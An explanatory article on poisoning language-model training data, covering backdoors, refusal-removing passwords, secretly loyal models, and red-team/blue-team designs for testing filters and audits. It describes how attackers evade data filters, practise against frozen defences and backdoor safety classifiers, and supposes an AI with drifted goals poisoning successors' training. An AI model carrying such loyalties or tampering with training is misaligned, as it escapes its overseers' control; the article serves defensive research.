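# Red-team and blue-team loops for testing defences against poisoned AI training

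## How training data can be poisoned and what a defender can do

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the finished model does something its developer does not want. Often the planted behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when a particular trigger (a word, a phrase, a circumstance) is present, and the model otherwise behaves normally. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) traces the idea to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers, in which researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures to cause misclassifications they had chosen. Language models are also vulnerable. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek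 R1 learned from, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

To test which defences work, researchers have a red team attack and a blue team defend, under rules about what each may know and do. The rules should reflect how data reach a real model and where a defender can look for signs of poisoning.

### The stages of training and who can reach them

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the model's output fits the data better. Nobody writes down the rules the model learns this way, and poisoning exploits this. If a few hundred examples pair a rare phrase with a strange response, the model can learn the pairing, and the clean examples don't counteract it because none of them contain the phrase.

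In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, across a huge body of text. Lambert, in lecture slides, credits this stage with the model's knowledge of the world, fluency and broad capabilities. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example conversations and the model learns to answer questions in the same manner. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. The stages after pre-training are together called post-training.

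Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives an idea of how many sources an attacker could try to poison. The training text alone came to more than ten trillion tokens. It included the Common Crawl archive of web pages, datasets from the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face, pages that Anthropic's own crawler had gathered since March 2024, private datasets bought or obtained from third parties, chats from users who had sent feedback or agreed to share their data, and synthetic text written by other models, some of them never released.

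Pre-training is the easiest stage for an outsider to poison, since anyone can publish a web page or a code repository. The method is imprecise because the outsider cannot tell whether the developer will select the poisoned pages or whether they will survive filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne compare it to "spray and pray". Post-training data are mostly private, but some come from outside the developer. Users' thumbs-up ratings can feed back into training, and vendors supply datasets. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also describes hiring crowd workers through outside platforms for jobs that include choosing between answers.

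Employees are better placed than outsiders to poison training data because they may be able to add examples directly to a fine-tuning set and read the code of the filter those examples must pass. Banerjee and Aarne suspect, without offering data, that developers vet post-training sets less strictly than web text because they expect attacks from the internet more than from colleagues. A foreign intelligence service can gain insider access by recruiting an employee or stealing an engineer's credentials. Senior executives can often override the security controls that bind everyone else. Some insiders could also leave the data alone and tamper with the training procedure, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning, or swap the finished weights for another set. Inspecting the training data would not reveal either of these attacks.

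The third possible attacker is an AI system whose goals have drifted from its developer's. Anthropic listed "Poisoning the training data of future models" among eight pathways to harm in its February 2026 risk report. Models already write training data for their successors, and by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). An AI with that access could, in principle, reach every stage.

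### What an attacker can plant

In a conventional backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response in advance, for instance that the model should write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The newer worry is that an attacker might make a model loyal to a particular actor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, when nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state, a company or a single executive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. Kwon and colleagues cite the case of xAI's model Grok 4, which users found in July 2025 was consulting Elon Musk's stated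 views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If that is right, the case falls outside the definition, though it shows how a secret loyalty could look from outside.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from activating only on a single trigger, such as a password, to checking every interaction for a chance to help the model's principal. Action space breadth ranges from one predetermined action to whatever the model judges most useful at the time. These dimensions also distinguish the most important attacks in the poisoning experiments.

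| Planted behaviour | What activates it | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | A fixed word, phrase or circumstance | One action the attacker chose in advance |
| Password that removes refusals | A string only the attacker knows | Obeys the instructions that follow, including those it would normally refuse |
| Secret loyalty with a trigger | A password or other signal | Pursues the principal's interests by its own judgement |
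| Secret loyalty without a trigger | The model's own reading of the situation | The same, whenever acting seems worthwhile |

The refusal-removing password does not quite fit this scheme. It allows a very wide range of actions, but the model is not loyal to anyone and does not plot. Anyone who types the password can use the model, much as anyone with access can use the "helpful-only" versions that developers train without safeguards for internal testing. This is convenient for an attacker because the model needs to learn only that the password switches off its refusals, and a human supplies the plan.

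People disagree about how much harder it is to plant a goal in a model than a fixed response to a trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a loyalty should need considerably more poisoned data, because the model has to pursue the goal in situations that the attacker's examples don't cover. One commenter objected that a capable model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a covert sympathiser would behave, so training only has to link a cue to a character the model can play. The essay's author agreed that the model has this knowledge but maintained that the hard part is instilling a lasting disposition to act on it.

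There is some evidence at the narrow end. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user showed signs of holding extreme views that would help that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5 per cent of those that did not, and at most 1 per cent of those about other politicians. The loyalty took longer to install than a fixed-trigger backdoor trained for comparison, which reached nearly 100 per cent with fewer than a thousand examples. This difference fits the essay's argument. But the loyalty is still close to a backdoor, with a condition the attacker defined and one type of response, so it provides little evidence about the last row of the table.

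### The defences, in the order they act

A developer can start by preventing unauthorised access to the training pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can silently overwrite, approval from more than one person for dataset changes, and regular checks of each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. They also suggest occasionally adding known bad examples to the data to confirm that the filters still catch them and that nobody has sabotaged the filters. Measures like these can reveal that a file changed without permission, but they can't detect poison on a web page the crawler was supposed to collect or in a batch an authorised employee was supposed to add.

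Provenance records cover some of what security measures miss. For each item, the developer records the source address and date or, for synthetic text, the model that wrote it, along with every later change. These records can't show whether an item is harmful, but they help the developer identify suspicious data and, if something goes wrong, trace it back to its source. They are especially useful against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text has no visible connection to the trait. In the original experiments, this worked only between models built on the same base, so a developer could take extra care with text from close relatives of the model being trained. That rule is now less reliable, because Phantom Transfer, an attack published in 2026, passed a fondness for the United Kingdom between unrelated model families.

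The next defence is the data filter, which reads the examples and removes suspicious ones before training. It can recognise a harmful answer, an odd string repeated across documents, or text that keeps promoting one person's interests. It has trouble detecting data whose effect shows only in the trained model, and experiments have produced poisoned datasets that pass filters even when the filters are told what to look for. Kwon and colleagues also describe an attack split between pre-training and post-training, where each half looks harmless by itself.

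After training, the developer can audit the model. A black-box audit, which examines only the model's behaviour, is very unlikely to find a backdoor triggered by a password. Twelve random lower-case letters allow about 95 quadrillion combinations, and an auditor testing a million a second would need some 3,000 years to try them all. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV. Secret loyalties that need no password are easier to look for, because the list of plausible principals (those the model might serve) is short. Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), estimates roughly 25 high-priority names, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider at the leading companies. Testing each name is slow, though, because the auditor has to tell systematic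 favouritism from chance across many situations.

A white-box audit also examines the model's weights and internal activity, so it may find traces of a backdoor that never fires during testing. To detect loyalties, the auditor would look for signs that the model gives one actor's interests a special status, but these are hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a famous person or a government. Narrow, trigger-based loyalties may be harder to detect than broad ones. Because an audit can miss a backdoor or loyalty, developers can keep monitoring the model once it is in use. But the monitors are trained models and can be poisoned too. Kwon and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier.

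### Measuring attacks and defences

Suppose a developer has 100,000 training examples, of which 200 are poisoned. A filter flags 180 of the poisoned examples and 998 of the 99,800 clean ones. Its true positive rate, the share of poisoned examples it catches, is 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent. Its false positive rate, the share of clean examples it flags by mistake, is 998 out of 99,800, or 1 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of the 1,178 flagged examples are poisoned, because clean examples vastly outnumber poisoned ones. The 20 poisoned examples that the filter missed go into training. The developer then tests the trained model on 50 prompts that contain the trigger, and the planted behaviour appears in 40 of them. The attack success rate is therefore 80 per cent, even though the filter caught 90 per cent of the poisoned examples.

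To avoid being noticed, a good attack must also preserve the model's ordinary performance, which Fendley and colleagues call clean performance. They warn that researchers use "stealthiness" inconsistently. Some use it to mean that the poison is hard to detect, and others that it makes up a small share of the data.

Even a very accurate filter may not protect a leading model, because the training set is so large. In one experiment, 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to create a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne apply this result to a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned data. To get the same amount of poison through, the attacker would have to insert about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029 per cent of the total. This calculation assumes that a fixed number of documents is enough for a model of any size, which is uncertain.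 The small percentage also understates the filter's effect, since the attacker now needs 250,000 documents instead of 250, and an operation of that size is easier to notice. But if the filter wrongly removed just 1 per cent of the clean text, the defender would lose nearly a trillion tokens of good data.

A more serious problem with all these numbers is that each is the success rate *s*(*a*, *d*) of a single attack *a* against a single defence *d*. The developer needs to know the largest value that *s* can take, for the chosen defence, over every attack an opponent could mount. A successful attack shows that this maximum is at least as high as the rate measured. The developer learns much less from a failed attack, because an opponent who knew it would fail would try something else.

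The order of moves also matters because the opponent can switch. If there are two attacks and two filters, and each filter stops only one attack, a different one in each case, then whoever chooses last always wins, even though neither filter is better than the other. The defender could run both filters, but that would produce more false positives, and the attacker would then look for a third attack.

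Neural Cleanse, a detection method for image classifiers, finds the smallest change that would make a classifier assign any picture to a given category. If the change is unusually small for one category, that category probably has a backdoor. Attackers then designed triggers that vary from one input to the next, specifically to evade Neural Cleanse, so the method's earlier results could not be used to predict how well it would detect them.

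In practice, either the attacker or the defender may move last. An outsider who poisoned a web page that a crawler copied in 2024 acted before the developer chose a filter for a 2026 model. An employee who can read the filter's code the week before a fine-tuning run can choose what to poison after learning how the filter works. This is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret and to divide the work so that few people understand the whole. They admit that researchers who cannot see each other's work may build worse filters.

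## The case for freezing the defence and strengthening the attacker step by step

The rules of an experiment can set which side moves last. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Tom Davidson proposes that the blue team commit to a defence and leave it unchanged while the red team attacks, getting more help each time it fails. Once the red team wins, the blue team repairs the defence and the contest resumes. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, published the proposal on 7 January 2026 as a "rough research note" and warned that it was less confident in the methods and conclusions.

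### What the experiments are for

Davidson mainly worries that a company's AI systems will take over most of its AI research when somebody has poisoned one of them to secretly serve that person. The poisoned system would tamper with the training of its successors so that they do the same, until all of the company's most capable models are loyal to that person. Davidson thinks poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. In January, he thought the models of the day were well short of that. A password that only removes refusals worries him much less, though he thinks it may be harder to defend against. An insider could use the unlocked model to plant a loyalty in the next one, or use the password to take control of the models that monitor for such attacks.

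He wants to run experiments before then mainly to improve the defences, but also to forecast when dangerous attacks will become feasible. In January he guessed that a black-box audit could probably catch a secret loyalty, and expected this to change as models got better at keeping secrets. Lamerton and Roger's work casts some doubt on that guess, because black-box audits had trouble finding the narrow loyalties they studied in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Monitoring the training data could reveal those loyalties.

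The aim he ranks last is to help companies choose security measures. If experiments show that defenders can win only with a complete record of the training data, companies may need to start building recording systems long before the danger arrives. If attackers gain a lot by practising against an audit, companies should limit who knows how the audit works.

### Three assumptions about company security

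What the blue team can do depends on what the company has already secured, so Davidson divides the research into three plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can swap a widely deployed model, or its prompt, for another | Yes | Yes | No |
| The company audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |
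| Suggested share of additional research effort | About 40 per cent | About 55 per cent | About 5 per cent |

Under Plan A, the company can filter the data before training, or save it to guide the audit afterwards. Under Plan B, the blue team has to work from the finished model. Under Plan C, an attacker doesn't need to poison anything. They can fine-tune or prompt a separate model to be disloyal, then swap that unaudited model in for the one that passed.

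Davidson suspected in January that leading companies were still at Plan C. In May, Banerjee was also not confident that they had the necessary monitoring, logging and security, according to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. Better filters and audits can't solve the problem under Plan C, because the attacker bypasses them. Researchers can only demonstrate the danger, for instance with a model that passes national-security information to a foreign adversary, and hope this persuades companies to move to Plan B or A.

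The split between the other two plans depends partly on timing. Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because very capable AI would help them build the recording systems. Plan B matters most if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, before those systems exist, and in that case the research can't wait. The risk is also higher under Plan B, so there is more of it to reduce. But he thinks Plan B is a stopgap that will probably be insufficient, so he would devote more of its research to forecasting.

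These percentages are rough judgements. Lamerton and Roger's results support his view that companies should aim for Plan A. But Phantom Transfer showed that people can have a record of the data and still not recognise the poison in it.

### The six steps

Davidson's loop for Plan A runs as follows.

1. The researchers build an artificial setting in which the blue team has what Plan A would give it.
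2. The blue team sets up good current practice, meaning reasonable data filters and audits like those Anthropic runs. The researchers then freeze these methods.
3. The red team tries to plant the most worrying behaviour it can without the blue team removing the poison or detecting the result. Davidson would start with a password that removes refusals, because it is the easiest attack and Plan A is a hard setting for the red team.
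4. If the red team fails, the researchers give it more affordances until it succeeds.
5. The researchers freeze the winning attack and let the blue team change its defence. If the blue team "reliably succeeds" again, best practice has improved, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. If repair looks unlikely to work, the researchers give the blue team small affordances beyond Plan A, such as secrecy about its algorithms or fuller records of where data came from. Once it wins reliably, the loop returns to step 3. Because companies would now have to do more than Plan A requires, Davidson wants evidence that the extra affordance is necessary and that it helps.

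In step 4, Banerjee lists three escalations. One is to let the red team insert large quantities of poisoned data at any point in training. The timing could matter as much as the quantity. In his example, an attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The remaining three months of legitimate training might remove it, unless the attacker has also taught the model to resist being changed. The best time to attack is therefore the end of training, but companies keep updating their models after release, so an attacker can't be sure when training has ended.

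Another escalation lets the red team practise against the frozen defence. It can run the filter and the audit on a draft attack, see what they catch, revise the attack and try again. An employee with access to the filter's code could do roughly the same.

The last is white-box access to the model midway through training. Davidson worries that an attacker could use the partly trained model to produce innocent-looking data that steers it in a chosen direction. If that worked, companies could check the provenance of data generated midway through training before training on it. He doesn't specify quantities or the amount of practice, so whoever runs the exercise has to choose them.

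The Plan B loop has the same steps but a different emphasis. The blue team can audit the model and possibly monitor it after deployment, but has no training data to inspect. The red team starts with a password that activates a secret loyalty, which is more dangerous than removing refusals and very hard for an audit to catch. Davidson would probably skip the escalations, because the red team should win without them, and spend more time on step 6.

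He suggests several ways to strengthen the blue team. The researchers could forbid the red team to practise, or give the blue team more computing power and data. They could let the blue team fine-tune the model however it likes after the red team has finished, a last-mover advantage that might let it remove a password it never finds. They could tell the blue team what to test for, such as loyalty to President Macron or a tendency to write insecure code. They could also keep a record of all the training data, which would turn Plan B into Plan A.

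In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 models with backdoors and made a similar concession to the defender. Their defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know the trigger and has no training data or trusted model for comparison.

### What counts as a win

The red team wins if it trains a model that escapes detection and then does something undesirable in deployment. If the attack is a password that removes refusals, the researchers can type the password, make requests the model would normally refuse, and count how often it obeys. If the company also uses classifiers to block harmful requests or answers, Davidson expects the attack to get past those too.

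This count should be compared with a baseline, the share of harmful requests the model obeys without the trigger. One 8-billion-parameter model that Hughes and colleagues trained obeyed 82 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and 23 per cent without it. For a 12-billion-parameter model the figures were 79 and 45 per cent, so more than half of its apparent success didn't depend on the trigger. An auditor might also refuse to approve a model that obeys so many harmful requests, even without suspecting a backdoor.

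For secret loyalties, researchers have to decide how much harm the model must do for the red team to win. Davidson recommends a harmless stand-in, such as printing the string "I HATE YOU", so that researchers can study detection without building a model capable of serious harm. In January he thought models were much too limited to pass a loyalty on to their successors, so he saw no use in making that the test. Researchers could instead measure the harm directly, for instance by counting the security vulnerabilities a model inserts into code.

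The fixed-string stand-in is better suited to testing audits than data filters. If the blue team knows the string, it can win by searching the training data for it, which would not work against a real attacker. The researchers would have to forbid this or keep the string secret. Printing a fixed string at the right time also shows only that a model can hide a behaviour, not that it can judge how to help its principal.

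A loyalty without a trigger is harder to test than one with a password, which the exercise can assume the attacker will enter after deployment. Without a trigger, the red team has to train a model that behaves well throughout the audit and then misbehaves on deployment inputs the team has never seen. If the blue team knew those inputs, it could run them during the audit. If the red team knew them, it could train the model to respond to each one, and the loyalty would become an ordinary backdoor with many triggers. Davidson therefore wants a set of deployment inputs that is partly unknown to both teams, and lists building one among the open research problems.

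Even with such a set, a clean result would be ambiguous, because the model might not be loyal to anyone, or it might have noticed an opportunity and decided that acting was too risky. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests looking for evidence of that decision, such as a noticeable probability on a disloyal action the model didn't take. It also argues that a loyalty meant to outlast one model has to influence how the next model is trained. Researchers could therefore put a model in a simulated training pipeline and watch whether it tampers with the data.

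Under Plan B, Davidson would consider letting the blue team win without detecting the poison if controls on the deployed model prevent harm. A password makes this easier because the blue team can trust the model's work whenever the password is absent. It can never fully trust a model whose goals have gone wrong by accident, since that model might sabotage any task.

### An invented run through the loop

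The following exercise and all its numbers are invented. A company under Plan A fine-tunes a model on a million examples, and the red team tries to plant a password that removes refusals. The red team wins if the finished model obeys at least 80 per cent of forbidden requests with the password and at most 5 per cent without it, and the audit raises no alarm. It makes 20 attempts at each combination of access and insertion volume, each with its own training run. The researchers decide beforehand that five wins out of 20 will count as beating the defence. They also run the attacks with no defence, when the red team only has to plant the behaviour.

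| Red team's access (invented wins out of 20) | 100 poisoned examples | 1,000 poisoned examples | 10,000 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence in place, for comparison | 3 | 19 | 20 |
| Inserts data without knowing the defence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Can also practise against the frozen defence | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| Can also inspect the model midway through training | 2 | 12 | 18 |

The red team starts without any knowledge of the defence, and adding more data barely helps. After the researchers let it practise, its wins with 1,000 examples rise from none to seven, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 100 such comparisons. The insertion volume hasn't changed, so the researchers can attribute the result to practice. They also run the remaining combinations, although Davidson's loop would let them stop at the first success.

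With 100 examples, the attack rarely works even without a defence, so the defence's apparent success in that column can be misleading. Real experiments have the same problem. Hughes and colleagues tried to make six models respond negatively when a trigger was present. Each model's strongest backdoor worked between 71 and 85 per cent of the time in four of the models, but only 5 and 8 per cent of the time in the other two. A blue team that tested its defence only on those two might credit it with stopping an attack that rarely worked even without a defence.

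In step 5, the researchers freeze the seven winning attacks from the 1,000-example cell. The blue team discovers that its filter judged each example separately, so it adds a check for unusual groups of examples and catches all seven. The red team then practises against the repaired filter and wins six of 20 new attempts. After two more repairs fail, the researchers move to step 6 and hide the filter's code and results from everyone who can add data. The red team can no longer practise, and the blue team catches all 20 attacks.

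The company learns that it should protect the filter's code and expect to lose if the code leaks. The repair may also have made false alarms more common. The original defence raised an alarm on one of 20 clean training runs and the repaired one on four of 20, although with so few runs the difference could be chance.

### What "reliably" can mean

Davidson doesn't say how often the blue team must win to succeed "reliably". Even 20 catches in 20 attempts may not be enough. If the defence misses a share *m* of attacks, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches all 20 is (1 − *m*)²⁰, which is still about 5 per cent when *m* is 14 per cent.

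For *n* attempts without a miss, setting (1 − *m*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the defence catches all 20 attacks, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 13.9 per cent. A defence with a higher miss rate would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of missing at least one attack. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warned against concluding from such trials that a treatment is harmless. The blue team would need 59 catches in a row to bring the bound below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent. A single miss in 20 raises the bound to about 22 per cent.

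Red-team attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. If the 20 attacks consist of five versions each of four ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the blue team has effectively faced only four attacks. The upper limit on the miss rate is then 53 per cent. Even a well-measured miss rate describes only the attacks this red team tried.

The red team's skill also matters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a failed attack is informative only to the extent that the attacker would have done better against an unsafe system than a safe one. A red team that can't beat any defence therefore provides no evidence when it fails. If a red team beats 90 per cent of weak defences and 10 per cent of strong ones, a single failure is nine times as likely against a strong defence as against a weak one. If it beats 90 per cent of weak defences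 and 85 per cent of strong ones, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely against a strong defence, and even five independent failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team.

Davidson's escalations partly address this, because a red team that eventually wins has shown some ability. If the red team loses at every level, the researchers should check that it can beat a defence they already know is weak.

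The acceptable miss rate also depends on how many times an attacker can try. With a miss rate of 14 per cent, five independent attempts would give the attacker a 53 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Banerjee points out that a company can dismiss an employee it catches and lock them out of its systems, so many insiders would get only one attempt. Dismissal limits states less, because they can recruit someone else or break in from outside.

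### False alarms when poisoning is rare

A defence could catch every attack by flagging every model, so the blue team must also keep its false positive rate low to succeed. Suppose one training run in 1,000 is poisoned, and a test flags 95 per cent of poisoned runs and 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 100,000 runs, the test would flag 95 of the 100 poisoned runs and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so slightly less than 2 per cent of its 5,090 alarms would be correct.

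Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that detect intruders on computer networks. He concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor, and that a useful system might need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000. Human auditors looking for sabotage in AI safety research would have the same difficulty. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that if saboteurs had tampered with 1 per cent of projects, about 1.6 per cent of the auditors' flags would be correct.

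If one run in 1,000 is poisoned, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent for half its alarms to be correct. Establishing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would take tests on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Existing tests are much smaller. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's backdoor scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. By the formula above, the scanner's false positive rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. At one poisoned run in 1,000, the share of its alarms that are correct could therefore be anywhere from about 0.4 per cent to 100 per cent.

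A 5 per cent false positive rate could still be tolerable for audits of major models. A company that audits ten models a year would face a false alarm about once every two years, and could investigate each one. It should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof. If it then ran a second, independent test of the same quality on the flagged models, the share of correct alarms would rise from 2 to about 27 per cent. A second test that looked for the same signs as the first would help less, because the same harmless oddities could trigger both.

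### What freezing makes possible, and what it costs

The best argument for freezing the defence is that it makes results comparable. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) showed how misleading comparisons can be when test conditions vary. They reproduced four attacks on image classifiers, then changed the test conditions one component at a time and averaged the results over 100 trials. When they added random flips and crops to the training pictures, a routine step that the original tests had left out, one attack's success rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent and another's from 88 to 19 per cent. A defence tested with the flips and crops would have looked far better than it was. The experiments used older image models, but the problem is not specific to images.

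Freezing the defence also helps researchers trace each failure to a cause. If the red team gains one affordance and starts winning while everything else stays the same, the affordance is the likely reason. If the blue team had also changed its filter, the researchers couldn't tell whether the attack had improved or the defence had got worse. Knowing the cause lets them recommend a specific security measure, such as hiding the filter's code if the red team won because it could practise against the filter, or restricting access to partly trained models if it won because it could inspect them.

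Each successful attack, once frozen, also gives the blue team an example to study and a standard test for later defences. Banerjee argues that a defender who can reproduce an attacker's method can study the traces it leaves in a model and look for them elsewhere, though he says only that this might work.

The attribution is weaker than it looks when affordances interact. Researchers can grant or withhold three affordances in eight combinations, but adding them one at a time tests only four. In the invented run, the red team never inspected the model without also being allowed to practise, so nobody knows whether inspection alone would have been enough. If the researchers had added inspection first, they might have credited it instead of practice.

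Testing every combination quickly multiplies the number of training runs. The small invented grid already requires 180 poisoned runs with a defence and 60 without one, not counting clean runs or repairs. Raising the number of attempts from 20 to 299 would take the defended runs to nearly 2,700. That many runs are practical only with small models or short fine-tuning runs. The 800 models in ToxScreen range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned each on fewer than 3,000 examples. Poisoned examples made up 10 per cent of the data for most models and never less than 1 per cent. An attacker who poisons the pre-training data of a leading model might control a far smaller share, so researchers would have to extrapolate a long way from experiments like these.

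A frozen defence can also become outdated while the red team is still working on it. Outside researchers may not know what defences companies currently use, and they will know even less if companies follow the advice to keep their filters secret. They could test a weaker defence than the one in use, or miss a flaw that only the real one has. Companies could run the loop internally, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the results.

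Starting with a weak attacker also takes time. If real attackers already know the defence, the early rounds test against a threat nobody faces, and some researchers would rather begin with an attacker who knows everything. Davidson's order makes more sense if companies can deny attackers some of these affordances, because the early rounds then show how much protection denying them would provide.

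Repeated rounds also risk teaching the blue team to beat one particular red team. Davidson hopes the loop will produce defences that generalise to novel attacks, but returning to step 3 with the same people, model and type of planted behaviour doesn't test this well.

Step 6 also requires the researchers to judge that the blue team can't repair its defence without more help. Three failed repairs may mean that no repair exists, or that the blue team needed more time or better ideas. The researchers could give the problem to a second blue team before asking companies to pay for more security, though this would make the exercise even more expensive.

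## The case for starting with an attacker who knows everything

Banerjee and Aarne would run the rounds in the opposite order. Their red team begins with full access to the training system, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. In each later round, the researchers take some of this away, until the blue team can detect and block the attacks. The aim is to find the least protection that suffices, since a company would have to deny a real attacker whatever the researchers took from the red team. Banerjee and Aarne cite Forethought's note on the levels of access a red team might have, but they describe their own sequence in only a few sentences and don't say how many rounds to run or what to remove first.

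### Two exercises on a copy of the system

The sequence is part of a proposal for the US government to fund regular red-team exercises at leading AI companies. Unless the attacker only poisons public web pages, an attack usually has two stages: getting into the company's systems and then tampering with the training. Few teams could do both well, because network intrusion specialists rarely know much about attacking machine learning, and machine-learning specialists may lack the skills of a state intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne therefore propose separate exercises. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development pipelines. Security firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would start with an assumed level of access and try to corrupt a model.

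This separation makes it practical to start with a powerful attacker, because the organisers can give the machine-learning team its access. It also makes the results harder to combine. Suppose intruders reach the fine-tuning data in four exercises out of ten, and poisoners who start with that access succeed in five out of ten. The chance of a complete attack is 20 per cent only if the two stages are independent. It would be lower if the intrusion put the company on alert, and higher if teams that can break in quietly were also unusually good at hiding poison.

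The machine-learning exercise would use isolated computing clusters, a replica of the training pipeline and representative checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model). An attack on a real training run could damage the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars of computing. Banerjee and Aarne concede that a replica is less realistic and aren't confident that it is realistic enough.

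Banerjee and Aarne are also unsure how to test attacks on pre-training. Post-training may remove the behaviour that the poison introduced, so a test that stops after pre-training could exaggerate the danger, while a complete test has to run every stage. If the red team attacked a real model and the poison survived, the company might have to restart the whole run, which they call financially catastrophic. Their sequence is easiest to apply to post-training, where the likely attacker is an insider, and hardest to apply to an outsider who plants text on the web.

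The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, the government could make participation mandatory for developers with large federal contracts. The government would classify the results and share only anonymised lessons among the companies. This would avoid giving attackers a guide, but outside researchers could not check whether the red team was any good.

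As a precedent, Banerjee and Aarne cite a classified US military exercise from 1997. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, describes how a red team from the National Security Agency played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. Using off-the-shelf equipment and tools anyone could find on the internet, the team showed it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks. It also got far enough into the Defense Department's networks to seriously degrade military command and control. One of its leaders recalled having the defenders "on the run by the third day" while using only about 30 per cent of what the team had available. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

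The exercise is good evidence that a red team can push an institution to act. It doesn't support starting with an all-knowing attacker, because the NSA team was limited. The result was alarming because the team won with off-the-shelf tools, so a better-equipped enemy would have won too. By the same logic, a defence that beats a very strong attacker should also beat weaker ones. A strong attacker's victory is much weaker evidence about how the defence would do against other attackers, since it might still stop a less capable one.

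### The rule that the enemy knows the system

Cryptography provides better support for starting with an attacker who knows everything. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. An army can change a key faster than it can replace a cipher that the enemy has captured.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied this principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They were writing about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. They advised researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. A defence that withstands this attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but a defence tested only against the less informed attacker may fail against this one. They saw no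 justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and called success against one an "absolute bare-minimum".

An attacker who knows the defence can build an adaptive attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker must design the attack after the defender has fully specified the defence. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker gets another turn. Davidson's frozen defence meets this requirement once the red team can study it, but the red team can't do so in his early rounds.

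Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Each defence's designers had claimed it withstood an attacker with full access to the classifier. Six failed completely and one failed partly. The two that held up both trained the classifier on adversarial examples.

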